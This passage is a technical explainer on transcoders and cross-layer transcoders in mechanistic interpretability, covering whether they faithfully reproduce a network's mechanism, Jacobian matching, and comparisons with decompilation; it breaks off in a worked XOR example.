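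Standard evaluations also leave open whether a transcoder computes its output the same way as the MLP it replaces. Dunefsky and colleagues counted the active features per token and measured how much worse the language model predicted text with a transcoder in place of an MLP. They also looked at 50 random features without knowing where each came from, and judged 41 of them interpretable. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders and found that it still produced qualitatively the same images. The paper concluded that the transcoders were faithful enough for tracing circuits, the chains of features behind a particular output. But the images are evidence only of similar behaviour, which different circuits could produce.

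The difference matters because researchers use transcoders to make general claims about a network. In Dunefsky and colleagues' method, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. This dot product is the same for every input, so it certainly describes how the transcoders connect two concepts in general, but it describes how the network connects them only if the transcoders work in the same way as the network.

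### Representation and computation

Before transcoders, researchers mostly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn to reproduce a list of activations from a small number of active features. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note from Anthropic's interpretability team, that the move to transcoders was a bigger change than he had appreciated. An SAE models representation, meaning what the activations contain. If its features are understandable and account for the activations, they are a valid description of that content, even if they make the network's next step hard to follow. A transcoder models computation, meaning how a layer turns one list of activations into another. It can have understandable features and low error but use a different mechanism from the layer's, and it may then go wrong on inputs unlike its training data.

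Ameisen and colleagues used the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for this concern in March 2025. They warned that even a replacement with no error on its training data might have learned a different function. Olah's note gave a concrete example in August.

The term "faithfulness" by itself is older and less precise. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) attributes to work from 2019 onwards the idea that a faithful explanation accurately represents the "true reasoning process behind a model's behavior". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps also match the model's. Dunefsky and colleagues call the output error in their loss "faithfulness loss", but it measures only behavioural faithfulness.

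"Mechanistic faithfulness" has more than one definition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits a network's own weights into components and tests the effect of removing some of them. It calls the components mechanistically faithful if the important ones are enough to produce the right output, no matter which of the others remain.

### A layer that computes absolute values

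Olah's example is a layer that turns each number in a list into its absolute value. It does this with two ReLU units per number:

```
y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(-x_i)
```

The first unit is active only for positive numbers, and the second only for negative numbers. The formula is the layer's whole mechanism, so we know the right answer in advance. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between -1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same units as the layer.

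Olah then made one input far more common than the rest. This input, `p`, has 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The layer does nothing special at `p`, where three of its units are active, one for each 1. But with enough repetition the transcoder learns an extra feature of this form:

```
y += p · ReLU(λ p·x - b)
```

In this formula λ is a weight inside the feature, unrelated to the λ in the loss. The dot product `p·x` is the sum of the first three numbers in the input. When this sum is large, the feature activates and adds a multiple of `p` to the output. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. A network may well have memorised some of its training data, in which case a transcoder should have features like this. Here the feature is a mistake, because the transcoder has memorised something the layer did not.

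With the illustrative values λ = 1 and b = 2, the sum at `p` is 3, so the activation is 1 and the output is exactly right with one active feature instead of three. At (1, 1, 0.5) the sum is 2.5, so the activation is 0.5 and the feature contributes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), while the layer outputs (1, 1, 0.5).

If a transcoder added this feature and left the ordinary ones unchanged, it would output 2 instead of 1 in each of the first three positions at `p`. The ordinary features therefore must change so that they are inactive at `p`, and in Olah's trained transcoder they did. They also offset part of the datapoint feature's error on other inputs. For example, suppose `ReLU(x_1)` becomes `ReLU(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)`, the features for the second and third numbers change in the same way, and the features for negative numbers stay the same. The table shows the first three numbers in each list.

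| Input | Layer's output | Datapoint feature alone | Whole altered transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) |
| (0, -1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.6, 1, 0.6) |

The altered transcoder is exact at `p` and on inputs with a single positive number. It is wrong when two of the numbers are large. It is also wrong when one is negative, because subtracting a negative number activates the other two features. Training would find a better compromise than these hand-picked weights, but using fewer features at `p` would still conflict with staying accurate elsewhere.

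### When datapoint features form

Olah gives two necessary conditions for a transcoder to memorise an input that the layer has not: the input must recur in the transcoder's training data, and the loss must penalise activity. When he varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the product of the two determined whether datapoint features formed.

The loss suggests why. At `p`, the ordinary solution has three activations of 1, so its sparsity penalty is 3λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. The datapoint feature's penalty is λ. If `p` makes up a fraction `r` of the training data, the datapoint feature reduces the average penalty by 2λr. It lowers the total loss when this reduction exceeds the extra error the feature causes on other inputs.

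To run this scan, Olah detected memorisation automatically, using a measure he calls crude. It takes a feature's contribution to the output at `p`, finds how far it extends in the direction of `p`, and subtracts the feature's largest contribution to any one of the first three numbers. Negative results count as zero. The datapoint feature above contributes (1, 1, 1), which has length √3, or about 1.73, so it scores 0.73. An ordinary feature contributes 1 to one number, and only 0.58 of that lies in the direction of `p`, so it scores zero.

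He also examined individual transcoders by comparing each feature's contributions, over many inputs, with those of the features he expected. Without repetition, the two agreed except for a small remainder. When `p` made up 5 per cent of the data, a share he chose to make memorisation marginal, the transcoder had a clear datapoint feature. The encoder vectors of the three features for the positive numbers in `p` had rotated, and those features no longer activated at `p`.

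### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

The layer and the transcoder give the same output at `p`, but they respond differently to a small change in the input. If the third input number falls slightly, only the third output of the layer falls, whereas the transcoder's datapoint feature makes all three outputs fall together. Two decompiled versions of a function can differ in a similar way, printing the same numbers until someone edits a variable.

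The Jacobian of a layer records all such responses at a given input. It is a table of derivatives, in which the entry in row `i` and column `j` is the rate at which output `i` changes as input `j` changes. For the first three numbers at `p`, the two Jacobians are:

```
Layer        Transcoder
1 0 0        1 1 1
0 1 0        1 1 1
0 0 1        1 1 1
```

The two Jacobians differ by 1 in six entries, so the sum of squared differences is 6. Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds this sum to the loss as an extra penalty.

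The Jacobian is a better guide to mechanism than the output because each active ReLU unit adds to it the outer product of the unit's output and input weights. Comparing the weights themselves would be less useful, since many sets of weights describe the same mechanism. The mechanism and the Jacobian both stay the same if the units are reordered, or if one unit's input weights and bias are doubled and its output weights halved. The Jacobian also shows which units are active together on which inputs, information that the weights alone do not provide.

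Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive. With 4,096 inputs and as many outputs, as in Llama 3.1 8B, each token would need a table of nearly 17 million entries. Olah avoids this with a random vector `v`:

```
||J_MLP - J_TC||²  =  K · E_v ||J_MLP v - J_TC v||²
```

`E_v` is the average over random choices of `v`, and `K` is a constant that depends on how the vectors are scaled. Backpropagation, which already computes derivatives during training, can calculate the right-hand side with little compute.

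The three-number example can be checked by hand if each entry of `v` is 1 or -1 with equal probability, which makes `K` equal to 1. For `v` = (1, 1, 1), the layer's Jacobian gives (1, 1, 1) and the transcoder's gives (3, 3, 3), a squared difference of 12. For `v` = (1, 1, -1), they give (1, 1, -1) and (1, 1, 1), a squared difference of 4. A quarter of all choices have three equal signs and give 12, and the rest give 4, so the average is 6. A single random vector gives a poor estimate, but the errors average out over a long training run.

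Training on derivatives predates transcoders. *DeepLight* (2026), which presents a network that predicts how light travels through tissue, describes it as an established method called Sobolev training. The researchers compared derivatives in only one sampled direction for each training image, and this improved both the accuracy of the derivatives and the network's performance on new cases. They wanted a good predictor, so the result suggests that the method is practical for large networks but provides little evidence about whether it recovers a mechanism.

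In Olah's example, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three numbers in `p` remained slightly rotated, so the transcoder still did not copy the layer exactly.

### Why a closer match may not be enough

A transcoder can lower the new penalty without learning the right mechanism. Olah compares this to gradient masking, a problem in adversarial attack research where networks learn to manipulate their own derivatives. Consider a feature `ReLU(x_1 - 0.99)`. When `x_1` is 1, its activation is only 0.01, so it adds almost nothing to the output or to an ordinary sparsity penalty, but its derivative is 1, the same as that of `ReLU(x_1)`. Features like this could correct a transcoder's Jacobian at `p` while a datapoint feature continued to produce the output. With larger weights, they could make the same correction with even smaller activations.

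A penalty that comes closer to counting active features discourages such features more strongly, and Olah found that it helped considerably. He also suggests penalising each feature's contribution to the Jacobian. This would take little computation, because when a feature is active, the size of its contribution is the length of its encoder vector times the length of its decoder vector.

An exact match between the Jacobians may not be desirable. Researchers think that real networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, which is called superposition. Suppose one active concept is spread over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other concepts. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong component for the active concept and nine weak ones for the others. An exact match would make the transcoder reproduce the weak components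 too, although he regards them as a side effect of how the network stores concepts. He therefore recommends pushing the Jacobians closer together without expecting them to match exactly. This leaves researchers without a clear threshold for how close is close enough, because a remaining difference could come from superposition or from a wrong mechanism.

Sparsity also limits how closely the transcoder's Jacobian can match the layer's. Each active feature supplies one simple component, so 50 active features supply at most 50, while the layer's Jacobian may have many more. At `p` the layer's Jacobian has three components, and no single feature could bring the squared difference below 2. The penalty that favours one feature over three at `p` therefore also favours a less accurate Jacobian.

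### How far transcoders diverge in real networks

Olah calls his note very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting. It covers one artificial layer, chosen because a transcoder could easily go wrong on it. Other work has applied the same comparison of Jacobians to language models, where nobody knows the right features in advance.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the original layer's in the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*. Larger transcoders appeared to match the original's Jacobian less well than smaller ones did. The researchers also tested an alternative in which each active unit applies a whole matrix to the input, so a few units can supply many components of the Jacobian. With the same number of active units, this alternative matched the original's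 Jacobian substantially better than a transcoder did. These results too are preliminary, but they suggest that adding features does not by itself bring a transcoder closer to the layer's mechanism.

A more detailed study, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), covers 13 openly available transcoders for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama model families. It found that many features were close copies of single neurons in the MLP. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 would mean that the two were proportional. The features that copied neurons reached the same score by themselves. All the other features together reached about 0.05.

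The transcoder could have a low total without using a different mechanism. The researchers also tested a pruned MLP, which keeps only the layer's most active neurons, and in late layers it matched or exceeded the transcoder's score. Since the pruned MLP consists entirely of the layer's own parts, some of the shortfall may come from sparsity. Sparsity is less able to explain the contrast between the two groups of features, because both belong to the same sparse transcoder.

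Retraining gives further evidence that the loss does not determine which features a transcoder learns. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With a million features in each, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and about half of those were copies of neurons. In another test, they started the encoder vectors near the directions of real neurons instead of at random. Training reached the same loss sooner, but 92 per cent of the features had encoder vectors resembling a neuron's, compared with 11 per cent after a random start, so the loss did not show which set of features was closer to the layer's own parts.

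Some features that do not copy neurons are easy to interpret. The researchers looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, and the transcoder's best candidate activated on the right phrase about three-quarters of the time, while single neurons almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the network represents these phrases. Like Olah's repeated input, a common phrase recurs in the training data, so a transcoder might gain a feature for it even if the layer has no corresponding part. The feature would be genuine if the network represents the phrase through several neurons at once, which is also possible.

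The study compared responses only to very small changes in the input. It did not test whether features that fail this comparison also fail when a researcher switches them off or amplifies them, and it does not show that transcoders are worse than earlier methods. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a transcoder and an SAE on a model whose true features are known. The transcoder's output had a normalised error of 1 per cent, and its decoder vectors had an average similarity of 0.71 to the true ones. The SAE's figures were 3.8 per cent and 0.47. Learning a layer's function therefore recovered the true features better than learning its activations did, but the transcoder's features differed clearly from the true ones despite its low output error.

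Researchers use each transcoder to predict the true output of one layer after a single non-linear step, so it cannot replace a long calculation with an entirely different one. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, which can reach the same sorted list in many ways but would probably have to be identical if their memory had to match after every step. A datapoint feature is still possible because it changes what happens within one step. Cross-layer transcoders can diverge more from the original model's calculation because one feature can write to the outputs of several layers.

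## Cross-layer transcoders that shorten a multi-step computation

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can leave out steps that the network takes, because its features write directly to later layers. Ameisen and colleagues chose this design because successive layers of a language model often strengthen the same concept. Per-layer transcoders, which imitate each layer separately, learn a similar feature at each of these layers, while a CLT can use one feature that writes to all of them. But a CLT can also leave out a step when a later layer computes something new from an earlier layer's result.

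### The equations and the loss

Each layer reads from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Let `x_l` be the residual stream at layer `l`, and `y_l` the output of that layer's MLP. A CLT computes its feature activations `a_l` and its imitation `ŷ_l` of the MLP's output as follows:

```
a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc[l] x_l)
ŷ_l = W_dec[1→l] a_1 + W_dec[2→l] a_2 + ... + W_dec[l→l] a_l
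```

JumpReLU turns numbers below a threshold into zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Each feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In a per-layer transcoder, the second line would contain only its last term.

Training minimises this loss:

```
L = Σ_l ||ŷ_l - y_l||²  +  λ Σ_l Σ_i tanh(c · ||w_i,l|| · a_i,l)
```

The first part is the output error, summed over all layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which `a_i,l` is the activation of feature `i` at layer `l`, and `w_i,l` is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. The researchers choose both λ and `c`. Tanh levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, however large its output is.

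Extra decoder vectors therefore add little to the penalty. Joining `N` vectors of equal length gives a vector only √N times as long, and tanh flattens the increase further. If a feature that writes to one layer has a value of 1 inside the tanh, its penalty is 0.76λ. Writing equally strongly to a second layer raises the penalty to 0.89λ, while using a second feature for that layer would bring the total to 1.52λ. With four layers, the total penalty is 0.96λ for one feature and 3.05λ for four.

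### Assembling the replacement model

In Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model, the CLT computes its features from the residual stream at each layer, and the model adds `ŷ_l` to the stream instead of the MLP's output. The rest of the original model is unchanged. The CLT was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model each layer receives a residual stream that already contains the errors of earlier layers, so errors can compound.

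This may help explain why even the largest CLT for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time in the test described in the first section. That CLT had an average of 88 active features per token and a normalised output error of about 11.5 per cent. Larger CLTs matched the original more often, and CLTs matched it more often than per-layer transcoders did.

The biggest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and its error was 21.7 per cent.

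### Exact agreement on one prompt

Because of these errors, Ameisen and colleagues study each prompt with a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens, and the numbers it uses to rescale the residual stream. They also record the CLT's error at every layer and token. The local model keeps all these values fixed and adds the errors back:

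```
ŷ_l + (y_l - ŷ_l) = y_l
```

The local replacement model therefore matches all the original model's activations and outputs on that prompt. This would be true with any CLT. Even if the CLT always output zero, the error term would equal `y_l` and the match would still be exact. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise explains that the error terms contain whatever the transcoders miss. The exact match is not evidence about mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues do not claim that it is.

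The local model is useful because, with attention and rescaling fixed, features affect one another linearly. Researchers can draw these effects as an attribution graph, which leads from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the output. Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so researchers cannot trace their causes.

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at an error term. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from errors, with more weight given to influential nodes. A CLT with no error would score 1 on both, whatever mechanism it used.

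### What the perturbation tests found

Ameisen and colleagues test whether the graph matches the original model's mechanism by changing a feature and checking whether the model responds as the graph predicts. On 20 prompts, they switched off individual features and measured the change in the model's output. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the size of this change better than its activation or its direct connection to the output did.

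They also compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. In tests of this kind, a feature's direct effect on the next feature is nearly bound to match the graph, because the researchers hold attention fixed and override the MLP outputs over a range of layers. A better test is whether the effect then spreads to further features as predicted.

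Finally, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, and compared all the resulting activity. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the response. Larger cross-layer transcoders did slightly worse. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

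Per-layer transcoders did about as well as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on direction. Their squared error was lower than the CLT's one layer after the change, but in the largest versions it then grew slightly faster.

The researchers also found a case where a CLT may have left out part of the mechanism. The prompt was `Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:`, which the model should complete with "Denmark". In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph puts the Copenhagen features in layer 1 and does not show this mutual reinforcement. If the original model does contain it, the CLT is unfaithful here, but nobody knows the model's true circuit.

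### A small network with a known circuit

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building a network whose circuit they knew. They described the work in a forum post and a workshop paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

The network computes `(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)`. Each input is 1 for true or -1 for false, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the network works in two steps:

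```
layer 1:  e = ReLU(a - b - 1)    f = ReLU(b - a - 1)
          g = ReLU(c - d - 1)    h = ReLU(d - c - 1)
layer 2:  i = ReLU(e + f + g + h - 1)
```

For the input `a = 1`, `b = -1`, `c = -1`, `d = 1`, the first layer gives `e = 1` and `h = 1`, with `f` and `g` at zero. The second layer computes `1 + 1 - 1`, so `i = 1` and the expression is true. If only one pair differed, the four intermediate values would sum to 1 and `i` would be zero.

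Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and none from the second layer. Four of the eight correspond to the four inputs that make the expression true, and they set both the intermediate values and the final one. Each of the other four detects a pair that does not differ and cancels the matching intermediate values.

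A simplified version with hand-picked weights shows how one step can replace two. This feature responds to the input above:

```
p = ReLU(a - b - c + d - 3)
```

Here `p` is `4 - 3`, or 1. Its first-layer decoder vector adds 1 to `e` and `h`, and its second-layer decoder vector adds 1 to `i`. Three similar features cover the other inputs that make the expression true and are all zero here. The CLT therefore computes `i` as `1 + 0 + 0 + 0`.

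| | Original network | One-step version |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values | `e = 1`, `h = 1` | `e = 1`, `h = 1` |
| Source of `i` | `e + h - 1` | `p`, read from the inputs |
| Final value | `i = 1` | `i = 1` |
| Final value if `e` is set to 0 between the layers | `i = 0` | `i = 1` |

The last row shows the difference in mechanism. In the original network, `e` helps to cause `i`, but in the one-step version `p` causes both. Lange and colleagues likewise note that breaking the link between the original network's layers stops it from working, even though the CLT's circuit contains no such link.

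This result also limits an argument for trusting transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues hoped that imitating every layer, not just the final output, would help keep a CLT's mechanism close to the original's. Olah's comparison with sorting algorithms, described in the previous section, rests on a similar idea. The CLT in this experiment matched the values after every layer but had the wrong connections between them.

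The researchers also trained per-layer transcoders on the network, which also reproduced its outputs perfectly. The second-layer transcoder read only the four intermediate values and activated only when the expression was true, as the original layer does. First-layer features could not supply the second layer's output. However, the design did not guarantee that the transcoder would recover the right circuit, as it did here, because the residual stream also carries `a`, `b`, `c` and `d` to the second layer, and the transcoder could have read them directly with features like `p`.

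### Whether the loss favours the shortcut

Lange and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty pushes a CLT towards one-step solutions, because when two solutions reproduce every output, their training losses differ only in the penalty. They found that the second-layer features stayed inactive when the penalty was strong enough and the CLT had enough features. This happened with about two active features per input across both layers.

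For the worked input, suppose that `c`, the activations and the individual decoder weights are all 1. The feature `p` writes to three values, so its joined decoder vector has length √3 and its penalty is 0.94λ. A two-step solution could use one feature for `e` and `h`, with a penalty of 0.89λ, and another for `i`, with a penalty of 0.76λ. These add up to 1.65λ, so the penalty favours the one-step solution on this input for any positive λ.

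The comparison is less clear over all 16 inputs. On average, 1.25 of the network's five neurons are active, compared with about two features in the trained CLT. A CLT that copied the neurons might therefore have been sparser as well as faithful. This comparison is rough because the researchers rescaled the outputs before training, which changes how much representing a zero adds to the loss. The experiment shows that training can reach the one-step solution, but it is weaker evidence that this solution has the lowest possible loss.

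Eight features can act as a lookup table for 16 inputs, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for a lookup table to cover. Lange and colleagues accept that a CLT for a language model might therefore have to keep more of the intermediate steps.

### Testing inputs outside the training data

A commenter on the forum post suggested giving the network inputs other than 1 and -1. The CLT's outputs might then differ from the original network's, and the per-layer transcoders might do better. The commenter considered this the real test, because a faithful model should also predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

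Lange agreed that the test was interesting but thought that faithfulness requires more. Two models with different circuits could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The commenter replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

The simplified one-step version supports Lange's point. Its four features give exactly the same `i` as the original network for every input between -1 and 1, not just for the 16 in the training data. For example, with `a = 0.8`, `b = -1`, `c = -1` and `d = 0.9`, both give 0.7. Outside that range they can differ, as with `a = 2`, `b = -1` and the other inputs at zero, where the original gives 1 and the one-step version gives 0. Setting `e` to zero, by contrast, reveals the difference even on a training input. The trained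 CLT has different weights and might stop matching the original at less extreme inputs.

Another commenter asked whether the missing step matters if a one-step CLT always gives the right output. Lange answered that a CLT is meant to help researchers learn how the original model solved the task, and that perfect outputs alone cannot show this.

### Evidence from language models

If CLTs shift work into features in early layers, those layers should have more active features than later ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders in the same way, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active in each layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

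In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in Qwen3-8B, a larger model with 36 layers. Their CLT activates exactly 360 features per token and can divide them freely among the layers. The number of active features per layer peaked in the middle, at 14.4 in layer 16, and fell to 0.9 in the last layer. With a JumpReLU CLT, the number peaked at the same layer.

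The early layers still received more features than expected, given that the first few were among the easiest to imitate. Layer 3, for example, had 13.8. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to early features being able to write to all later layers with little extra penalty, as Lange and colleagues had proposed. The incentive to use early features therefore seems to exist in a larger model too, but it does not always concentrate most of the activity in the early layers.

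Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B built using a CLT and per-layer transcoders that other researchers had trained. The paper's text describes 60 prompts, though a figure caption gives 45. With per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally to the most likely next token, whereas with the CLT nearly all the contribution came from features in the first two layers.

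This is weaker evidence of skipped steps than it seems. The graph counts everything a feature writes under the layer where the feature reads its input, so a CLT that correctly merged several layers of amplification into one early feature would also shift the contribution towards the start. The two sets of transcoders also came from different projects, so other differences in training may have contributed to the shift.

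The most detailed case concerns the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The two kinds of transcoder suggest different explanations:

- The per-layer graph has one group of features that promotes forms of "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. General knowledge of grammar and specific memory appear to work together.
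- The CLT graph has features for "sell" and for the commas in this list, but they connect mostly to features in the first two layers. The prediction looks like a memorised lookup.

Lange and colleagues then checked whether the present-tense features were specific to this licence. The features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers steered them negatively, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The features had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. The CLT had no counterpart to these features.

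The steering results show that these features can influence the model in several contexts, so leaving them out may hide a real step. But the results do not show that the per-layer graph describes the whole prediction correctly. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model might use a shallow lookup here, in which case the per-layer transcoders would have added steps that the model does not perform.

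### What per-layer transcoders cost in return

Per-layer transcoders make graphs longer and harder to read. On the Copenhagen prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found a path through seven features that all represented Copenhagen. For an analogy about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. Longer chains are also more fragile, because a researcher cannot trace further back if the transcoder for one layer has missed the feature.

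Unexplained errors also account for more of the influence in per-layer graphs than in CLT graphs. On a prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, the per-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.37, compared with 0.61 for the CLT. The replacement scores differed more than the completeness scores, which were 0.78 and 0.80, because small errors at each step add up along a path. These scores come from one prompt, but the researchers found that moving to CLTs was also the largest improvement in method across their test set.

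For the same number of features, a CLT with `n` layers has about `n/2` times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders. But Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did as well or better with the same training compute, because they needed fewer features.

A researcher who chooses per-layer transcoders to keep the intermediate steps therefore accepts more duplicates and more unexplained influence. Comparing both graphs for the same prompt can show where the choice matters. Lange and colleagues also recommend testing any feature that a CLT has merged across layers by blocking the information passing between those layers. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce the same feature. If it breaks, the later layer was probably using an intermediate result that the CLT has left out.

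### Attempts at repair

Lange and colleagues think changing the sparsity penalty is the most promising repair to try first. The penalty would add up the lengths of the separate decoder vectors instead of measuring the length of the joined vector, so writing to `N` layers would count `N` times as much as writing to one, rather than √N times.

Another commenter had tried this with CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The experiment was informal, but the tanh in the penalty may help explain the result. In the earlier example, a feature that writes to two layers would now have a value of 2 inside the tanh and a penalty of 0.96λ. Two separate features would have a total penalty of 1.52λ, so the new penalty reduces the advantage of a shared feature but doesn't remove it.

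CLTs that select a fixed number of features have no such penalty to correct. Zhuo and colleagues rank each feature by its activation times the length of its joined decoder vector, so writing to more layers makes a feature more likely to be selected.

Lange and colleagues also suggest limiting each feature to writing to nearby later layers, for example the next five. This would prevent long jumps and reduce the resources needed for training, but a feature could still skip a step within its range. It would also split some amplification chains that a CLT now represents with one feature.

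A fixed number of active features in every layer would stop a CLT from leaving a layer unused. Zhuo and colleagues tested this, but as a comparison for their flexible method. With ten active features per layer, the share of variation in the MLP outputs that the CLT failed to explain rose only from 27.1 to 27.6 per cent, while the average replacement score fell from 0.62 to 0.58. However, features in early layers could still write to all later ones, so the active features in a later layer need not represent the step that the network takes there.

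## Which structure counts as the original and what could identify it

To judge the structure of decompiled code or a replacement model, researchers need an original to compare it with. Decompiled code has two possible originals, the programmer's source and the binary, and their control flow can differ. A replacement model has only one, the trained network's computation, and researchers have not agreed on how to describe that computation or how to tell when an explanation matches it.

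### The source and the binary as targets

According to Basque and colleagues, an optimal decompiler's output would have as many gotos as the source and an edit distance of zero from it. A spurious `goto` is an error by that standard, but it often describes the binary correctly. In the jump-threading example, the binary contains two copies of `print(2)` and a jump past the later test of `b`. A pattern-matching decompiler shows the copies and the jump, while SAILR merges the copies and puts the test back.

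SAILR's output is therefore closer to the source and further from the binary. If `a` and `b` are both true, the decompiled code tests `b` again after the second print, which the binary does not do.

The difference matters to an analyst who patches the binary. If the analyst overwrites the copy of `print(2)` that follows `print(1)`, the program behaves differently only when `a` and `b` are both true. Code that shows two copies makes this clear, but SAILR's code has a single `print(2)`, so the analyst would expect a change in every case. The single call is more useful to an analyst who wants to know what the programmer intended, or who plans to edit the recovered code and recompile it.

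Some spurious gotos misdescribe the binary too, such as those that a decompiler writes because it wrongly assumes that a call returns.

A decompiler could match a binary's control flow exactly by writing every jump as a `goto`, but few people would want to read the result. Researchers who study neural networks have a similar problem, because a network's weights describe exactly what it computes but are unreadable.

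### What a network has instead of source code

Nobody writes the algorithm that a trained network uses. Its developers choose the data and the loss, which determine what outputs training rewards but do not specify how to compute them. No readable earlier version exists, so "the mechanism the network uses" can only mean what the weights do when the network runs, which corresponds to the execution of a binary. The exceptions are networks that researchers build by hand, such as the one Lange and colleagues used to test cross-layer transcoders.

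A tidy replacement is therefore harder to justify for a network than for a program. SAILR can leave out a jump in the binary because the source probably did not have it. The designers of a CLT have no author's version they could use to justify leaving out a step.

Replacement models still resemble decompilers in one respect. Several forms can produce the same outputs, and a preference for tidiness determines which one is used. DREAM repeats conditions because it must avoid gotos, and Olah's transcoder memorised an input because doing so kept its activations sparse.

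But SAILR also relies on knowledge of the changes a compiler makes. Training a neural network does not start with a readable program and rewrite it, so researchers have no such changes to reverse.

Decompilers can preserve a program's behaviour exactly, while replacement models only approximate the behaviour of the original network. When a replacement model makes a wrong prediction, a researcher may not know whether it uses a different mechanism or is an imprecise copy of the right one.

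Finally, a binary has an agreed unit of description, the machine instruction. At the lowest level, a network only multiplies, adds and applies simple functions, and a complete record of these operations would explain little. Researchers want to describe networks in larger parts but disagree about what those parts are. Bushnaq and colleagues say in a footnote that one would first have to accept the philosophical position that true mechanisms exist in networks other than toy models. Their method assumes only that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. They argue that if it did, it would have no separable parts to find.

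### Several circuits in one small network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. Méloux and colleagues asked in 2025 whether only one explanation can meet the field's usual standards. They trained very small MLPs on Boolean functions so that they could list and test every candidate explanation. In this work, a circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour, and an interpretation assigns a logical operation to each part of the circuit.

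Researchers sometimes look for a circuit and then interpret it, and sometimes propose an algorithm and then look for where the network implements it. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches, and neither gave a unique answer. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which surveys this work, they found several circuits with no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the causal structure of a single network.

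A small network built by hand shows how this can happen. It computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

```
u = ReLU(a - b)        v = ReLU(b - a)
w = ReLU(a + b)        t = ReLU(a + b - 1)
y = u + v + w - 2t     (the answer is "true" if y is above 0.5)
```

| Inputs `a`, `b` | `u + v` alone | `w - 2t` alone | Whole network, `y` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
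| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 10 | 10 | -8 | 2 |

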